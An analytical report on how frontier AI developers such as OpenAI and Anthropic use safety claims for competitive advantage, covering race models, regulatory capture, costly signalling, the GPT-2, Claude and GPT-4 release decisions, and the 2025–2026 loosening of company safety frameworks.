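# Geopolitical competition and the strategic use of AI safety claims by frontier developers

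## How a safety claim can serve a competitive purpose

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Occasionally one withholds a finished model, delays it or limits who may use it, and gives safety as the reason. Some have also asked governments to restrict what other companies build or sell. In each case the company uses a safety framing, meaning it presents a decision or demand as a way to prevent harm from AI, whatever other purposes it has. Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and most come from the United States or China, whose governments treat AI as a field of national rivalry. A safety claim can help a developer win business, burden a rival or shape a law. Strategic use of a safety claim means using it to gain such an advantage over rivals, regulators or other states.

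A strategic safety warning can still be true, and the people who issue it can believe it even as their company profits from it. Whether the warning is true depends on what the model can do, whether it is sincere depends on what the people in charge believed and wanted, and whether it is useful to the company depends on how customers, rivals and officials responded. Neither the company's gain nor its founder's evident sincerity therefore proves whether the danger is real.

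The best-known American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Governments buy these companies' models, regulate the companies and impose export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The US defence department has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. Foreign governments may also imagine closer ties than exist, and so see a company's choice of customers as a government decision. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension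 of American state power.

Writers disagree about how far the United States and China are racing to develop AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction, that its promoters are almost all in the West, and that the actual race to human-level AI is between companies based mostly in the United States. On that view, a company that invokes China may be thinking of an American rival. The same work also cites journalists who recalled that President Biden's senior officials brought up China in every private conversation about AI, so at least some American policymakers believed in the race.

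### Release decisions under competition

A release decision determines whether a developer makes a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The most permissive choice is to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. With general access, the public uses the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. Restricted access limits use to vetted people or organisations. Anthropic chose this option in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the model went only to selected technology partners because of its cybersecurity abilities. A developer can also release nothing,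 or stage a release by moving from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many.

Withholding a model usually costs its developer money, because the model earns little while training bills fall due and customers who want the capability may sign with someone else. But withholding it can also protect the developer from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a public model's outputs to acquire some of its abilities at lower cost. Some models are also too expensive to serve to everyone. An outsider who sees only that a model stayed in-house cannot tell which reason mattered most.

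Competition affects a developer's decision to release a model or wait mainly through what its rivals are about to do. If a rival will soon release something similar, waiting loses sales and prevents little harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the fear of a winner turning its lead into a decisive advantage could also drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners and push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Some developers allow for competitive pressure in their safety policies, which are published statements of the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. A competitor clause in such a policy lets the developer relax its requirements because of what rivals do.

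### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 therefore does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

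Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), capped at 1, which is total safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race totally safe, but the five-team race still ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time.

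More surprisingly, in the two-team race with full enmity, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when teams learn about capabilities, whether each team learns only its own or everybody's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to the harm from extra teams. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, more entrants make the race safer because a weak team is then less likely to win. The result about information applies directly to safety announcements, because a developer that describes a powerful model while withholding it still tells its rivals where they stand.

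*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. In every period, a state may wait, deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states would rather lose than see a disaster.

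The laggard in this model has good reason to wait, because catching up would let it deploy the same capability at lower risk. It deploys early when losing would hurt badly and its existing, cruder technology has a decent chance of winning. Within limits, more of one condition can make up for less of the other, but the laggard will still wait if either its technology is hopeless or it is on tolerable terms with the leader. A close race is therefore safer than a race with a hostile and capable laggard, but more dangerous than one in which the laggard has no real chance. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by taking risks of its own, in order to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

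In the model, safety research can also increase risk, because making a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, an effect called risk compensation. In one numerical example with enmity at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above that point the laggard may hold back, and above about 20 per cent the leader may too. Research that cut the danger from just over 20 per cent to just under 17 would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe caution against using these results as a guide to widening or narrowing the gap between great powers. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity, the only quantity in their model that never lowers the risk when it rises.

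Direct evidence that people behave this way is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose in each round between safe development, worth one step of progress, and unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The preregistered predictions failed: players behaved no differently at 60 and at 90 per cent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development, but that link was statistically significant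 in only one of the two fullest regressions. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test the shared disaster at the centre of both models. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that developers pay more attention to each other than to the hazard.

In both models, safety only slows a team down, and nobody can make claims about it. The same is true of a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared hazard. Real developers make claims constantly, and claims about safety can offset some of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

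### Four routes to advantage

Most obviously, a safety claim can improve a developer's reputation. Customers can rarely check a model's safety themselves, so they rely on what they think of the company. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is, and sounds more credible than a boast. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" while neglecting the everyday harms of its chatbot, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A defender can answer that a company that has sold itself on caution loses more than others do when it is caught being careless.

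A safety claim can also raise competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this kind of strategy with predatory pricing, which lowers a competitor's revenue. Regulation is well suited to it, because a rule that one firm asks for and can easily afford may ruin others. Suppose a mandatory test costs $10 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 50% for a start-up with $20 million. A ban on publishing model weights costs nothing to a company that never publishes them. When the chemical maker DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs ahead of schedule, some analysts suspected that it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt rivals who had no substitutes to sell, although CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

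Regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape regulation for their own benefit, goes further than a single costly rule. In the classic source, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under. He held that firms with political influence gain more from control over entry than from cash, because newcomers would arrive to share the cash. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

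Stigler's best example is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not threaten, and where the roads were better. The laws reflected both concern for the highways and the interests of the railways.

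Later writers have qualified Stigler's theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman takes the milder view, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that rules that do make people safer can still favour large firms. Established drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators, and many smaller American banks disappeared under the financial rules of 2010. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists ways capture can happen without bribery, such as through superior expertise, staff who move between agencies and firms, and the power to set the agenda.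 AI fits the conditions under which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds the tendency towards capture strongest: technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how people acting on principle and people acting from self-interest come to support the same law. Baptists lobby for bars to close on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the closing because it shuts their competitors for a day. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had found while working in government that some industries feared losing the costly rules that bound them. Applied to AI, the theory predicts coalitions of safety advocates and market leaders. It doesn't address whether the advocates are right, and one person at a frontier developer may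 have both motives.

The remaining route is securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival and so justifying measures outside ordinary politics. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea in Copenhagen, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) says it usually leads to extreme responses beyond the control of law and politics. Securitisation works only if an audience accepts the threat, as *‘Securitization’ revisited* stresses, but that audience need not be the whole public. Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with the consent of Parliament but without the moral support of public opinion. An AI company may need to convince only a handful of officials.

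*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that the major AI companies thoroughly adopted national-security language when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, and argues that such language turns ordinary policy choices into binary questions of survival. A company can use this language to resist rules by arguing that they would hand victory to China, or to demand restrictions on Chinese competitors. Securitisation theory concerns how an audience comes to accept a threat, so other evidence is needed to establish whether the threat exists.

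### When withholding a model reveals a motive

If safety claims are this useful, outsiders need a way to tell a careful company from one that only wants to look careful. The standard tool is the costly signal, an action that reveals a motive because it would not be worthwhile for anyone without that motive. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI and includes a case study on the release of language models. It distinguishes four mechanisms. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model. It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for example for testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification. Reducible costs come up front but can shrink later, as when a developer invests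 in models whose workings people can interpret. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers fakeability, or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

In a simple example, withholding a model costs a firm C in lost business, earns it G in reputation, and prevents harm that a careful firm values at H. The careful firm withholds if G + H is greater than C. A purely self-interested firm ignores H and withholds only if G is greater than C. An observer can therefore infer from withholding that a firm is careful only when C lies between G and G + H, because only then would the self-interested firm release the model.

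| Situation | C | G | H | Careful firm | Self-interested firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reward for caution | 100 | 50 | 80 | withholds | releases |
| Large reward for caution | 100 | 120 | 80 | withholds | withholds |
| Rival releases an equivalent model with probability 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 40 | releases | releases |
| Little business to lose | 40 | 50 | 80 | withholds | withholds |

When the reward for withholding a model is modest, the careful firm values withholding at 130 and release at 100, so it withholds. The self-interested firm values withholding at only 50, so it releases. If the reward rises to 120, both firms withhold, and the public can no longer tell them apart. Greater public admiration for restraint therefore makes restraint weaker evidence of a firm's motives. Both firms also withhold when the model would have earned little anyway, perhaps because it is too expensive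 to run, so outsiders need an estimate of C, the earnings given up, before they credit any firm for its restraint.

What a firm expects its rival to do matters as much as the reward. If there is a 0.5 probability that a competitor will release an equivalent model anyway, withholding prevents only half the expected harm. H then falls to 40, and even the careful firm releases, since 90 is less than 100. At these numbers, it withholds the model only if it puts the chance of a rival release below 37.5 per cent. A release therefore does not prove indifference to harm. Two careful firms that each expect the other to release will both release, and each will take the other's release as proof that it judged its rival correctly.

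H in this sum is the harm the firm believes it prevents. A firm that sincerely overestimates its model's danger will make the same sacrifice as one that has measured the danger correctly, so even a perfect signal of motive is no evidence about the hazard. The signal also weakens over time. Patell and Guest, writing about states, observe that an aggressive actor may feign restraint and wait if the eventual prize is large enough, and that intentions can change after the signal as people leave and temptations grow. Both problems also apply to companies, since a developer can gain a reputation for restraint one year and release the model the next.

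### Questions for each case

Five questions follow for any occasion on which a developer gives safety as its reason.

- Was the danger real? The best evidence is what the model did in tests or in use, and what happened once others had the same capability.
- Who could check it? A claim that independent testers or a government examined carries more weight than one that rests on the developer's word, and a developer that withholds a model also withholds the means of checking.
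- What did the claimant pay? Lost revenue, lost contracts and legal trouble count. Revenue that the company could not have earned anyway does not.
- What did the claimant gain? Gains may arrive as customers, investment or influence over a law, or as a burden on a competitor, and they may arrive without anyone having planned them.
- Did its conduct match its words? A company that calls a capability too dangerous to release and then sells it a few months later owes an account of what changed: the safeguards, the evidence or the competition.

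## Models withheld or described only in part before 2024: GPT-2, Claude and GPT-4

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic made three decisions that people still cite in arguments about newer models. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic kept its first Claude model private in 2022 to avoid speeding up competition. In 2023 OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but would not explain how it had built the model, giving competition and safety as its reasons.

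### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and found that it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications*, on 14 February 2019, that it would not release the full model, the training data or the training code. It published a technical paper and a version about 8 per cent of the full size.

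OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI also reported that, even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of the samples were reasonable, and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

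In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2. It would study the effects of each version before publishing the next, while selected partners in AI and security research worked with the larger versions.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | It feared deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
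| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a comparable model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

For six months, other developers mostly followed OpenAI's example. In its August follow-up, OpenAI reported that no group that had reproduced GPT-2 had published a full-size version. The AI company Hugging Face took a similar staged approach, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, whose researchers had built a comparable model called GROVER. Later in August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica with 1.5 billion parameters. By November, even larger models were public. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, so that developers of future models would have one complete staged release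 to study.

Research by OpenAI's partners showed that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and got it to produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the half-size version scored 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

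OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, which is too low for a website to rely on alone. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent.

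OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of actual misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Because it published this finding together with the full model, the finding reflects experience with the smaller versions and other groups' replicas, not public use of the version OpenAI had held back.

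### The charge that the warning was marketing

OpenAI's February announcement of GPT-2 never called the model "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* attributes the phrase to media coverage and calls for the model's release, which many researchers wanted. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) also made a case for release, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen wrongly. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare, while OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the attempt to set a precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also defended OpenAI and rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily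 on social media for the truth.

In 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of repeating the GPT-2 routine with a new model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up the routine as "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had signed the GPT-2 announcement before they helped to found Anthropic. OpenAI did eventually publish GPT-2, but that is not evidence of bad faith, because a staged release is supposed to end in release. The lack of visible harm is not evidence of bad faith either, since an honest mistake would have had the same result as a publicity stunt.

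OpenAI had no commercial product in February 2019, so it gave up almost no revenue by withholding GPT-2. The announcement brought it wide attention and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. By the costly-signal test, withholding the model is weak evidence of good motives, because a company that cared only about publicity would have done the same. But such a company would have had little reason to report flaws, such as GPT-2 writing about fires under water, or to predict that others would soon reproduce the model.

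OpenAI may have overestimated how useful GPT-2 would be to a propagandist, who would have had to read and discard half of the output. The delay may also have helped by giving researchers time to study synthetic text, but the main defence from those months was a detector that OpenAI considered inadequate on its own. People may also have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing, since machine-written text is hard to detect. A modest overestimate fits the evidence best, though the other explanations remain possible.

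The false alarm over GPT-2, which could not reliably stay on topic, is poor evidence about later models that can break into computer systems. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became more reliable and coherent, and outputs have since become far more so. The false alarm is still a fair reason to ask the people who raised it for test results the next time they raise one.

### Claude, held back in 2022

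Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021, did not announce at the time that it was withholding its first model. It disclosed the decision in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in March as it began to offer Claude to customers. The company explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it generally avoided publishing work that would speed up AI progress and tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

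Anthropic worried about how competitors would respond to Claude, whereas OpenAI had worried about what users would do with GPT-2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the technology safely, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic had withheld Claude, but rumours about it spread and helped to start the race anyway. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a Reuters report based on four people familiar with the matter and carried by Inside Retail. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. OpenAI's haste fits Armstrong, Bostrom and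 Shulman's model of a race.

ChatGPT quickly became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. James Vincent of The Verge reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that by March 2023, Google and Microsoft were rushing to add AI to their products, often setting aside earlier ethical concerns. Microsoft had recently laid off a team that checked whether its AI products followed ethical guidelines.

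Amodei said in 2026 that the delay had probably gained the world a few months, according to NDTV. That is plausible if Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in summer 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, so building Claude may have brought the race forward by about four months. This supports critics who think Anthropic adds to dangerous competitive pressure simply by building frontier models, a view Billy Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME.

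In *Decoding Intentions*, CSET interpreted the delay as a costly signal. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product. The future revenue it gave up was, in CSET's terms, an instalment cost, and CSET thought Anthropic was trying to promote industry norms, not to win a larger market share later. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

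Perrigo estimates that Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in summer 2022 likely cost it billions of dollars, and Amodei believes it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Both judgements benefit from hindsight. Losses reveal a company's motive only if it expected them when it decided, and few people that summer foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Anthropic then had about 50 employees and might have struggled to serve a large public. Amodei did know that a release could bring fame and fortune, so he was giving up something, though probably much less than the later estimates suggest.

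Anthropic did not advertise a dangerous model in 2022, so the accusation that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity does not fit this case. But outsiders learned what Anthropic had given up only afterward, and mostly from the company. According to Perrigo, the delay led many people in the AI safety community to consider Amodei more credible than Altman. By mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion. Amodei remained unsure about the decision, saying that it was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

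Some people who followed Anthropic concluded that it would always stay slightly behind the best public models. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model publicly available. The delay in releasing Claude was good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in 2022, when the company was small and had no customers, but much weaker evidence of what they would do once they had a product and investors.

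### GPT-4 and the undisclosed recipe

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and let paying customers use it, but withheld information about how to build such a model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, and cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One of its charts shows that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The chart gives computing power only as a fraction of what GPT-4 used, so a competitor could learn that the method worked but not how much compute to buy.

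Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected the safety reason to grow stronger as models became capable of great harm. His answer is unusually good evidence of motive, because a company trying to disguise a commercial decision as a safety measure would be unlikely to rank competition first. Outsiders could have inferred little about motive from the secrecy alone, since withholding details of a successful product loses its maker few sales and slows down imitators.

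Critics thought the secrecy itself made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car never trained in snow. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but asked how outside researchers could propose fixes for a system they knew so little about. Sutskever agreed that more study of the models would be good, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Others suspected a legal motive for the secrecy, because image-generating companies were already facing lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever replied that training data was a technology like any other, but did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

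OpenAI did publish a system card, a long account of GPT-4's risks and its attempts to reduce them. CSET discusses this card alongside the Claude delay as another way for a company to signal its intentions. OpenAI also promised to share technical details with more outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons for withholding details were good but that individual companies should not make such decisions alone. The secrecy protected OpenAI against well-funded rivals for about a year at most, since Claude 3 outperformed GPT-4 in March 2024.

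Much of the anger concerned OpenAI's name. Fortune (2023) reported that one researcher suggested "ClosedAI" instead. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it had promised to collaborate freely with others. Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong," when Vincent asked him why that had changed.

An early email from Sutskever complicates that answer. OpenAI published it with several others in March 2024, after Elon Musk, one of its founders, had sued it for abandoning its original mission. Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other leaders in January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that published research would help an unscrupulous group that had enough hardware build an unsafe system. He thought the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share its science. He added that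 sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed.

The safety argument for secrecy therefore predates any product OpenAI had to protect, so the company did not invent it for GPT-4. But the email also shows that openness helped OpenAI compete for researchers. The company was publicly promising to be open while its chief scientist privately expected it to become less so.

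In 2023 Sutskever also predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but no such consensus formed. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer asked whether the turn away from openness had been unnecessary and even bad for OpenAI's business. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models.

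## Company safety commitments loosened for competition, 2025–2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 without following a published rule. Since 2023, the larger developers have written safety policies meant to settle such decisions before launch dates and rivals' announcements add pressure. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, and Anthropic in February 2026, to make their own safety requirements depend more on what competitors do.

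### From threshold to pause

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a policy by December 2025. Under a typical policy, the company picks a capability that would make a catastrophe easier to cause, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards, such as filters on its answers or better protection against theft of its weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

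OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can, for instance, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders make the decision.

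The company therefore designs the tests, judges the results and can amend the rules. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither kind. California's SB 53 recently added some outside pressure by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation of it, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

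### OpenAI's competitor clause

The framework of 15 April 2025 considers what happens if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's own precautions would then prevent less harm. In that case OpenAI may lower its requirements for the capability concerned, subject to these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
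- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The duty to acknowledge a change is the most useful of these conditions to outsiders, because they can hold OpenAI to it later. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it seems. If a rival's filters stopped 60 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still meet it. The only other limit on such a drop would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. The more careless the rival, the more easily OpenAI could judge the drop acceptable, because another weakly guarded model adds less to a danger that already exists.

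Competition can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a release's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, although OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, openly listed the clause among the main changes. Fortune (2025) reported that critics noticed it at once, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, thought the framework was clearer than the old one and much better on the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,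 he objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

Other companies had already made allowances for competition, though less explicitly. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's threshold depends on how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, according to extracts that METR collected. A Meta model that only matched the capabilities of a rival's public model might therefore never cross the threshold, and Meta would have no adjustment to announce. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry.

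### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put those measures in place in time, it would pause. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also loosened the next level of security, which no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that level.

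Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the policy far more. It took effect on 24 February 2026, in the same weeks as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all frontier developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm by using its models or stealing their weights. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, test its models and safeguards more systematically,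 and publish the results. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public but "not hard commitments". It must bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models, it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

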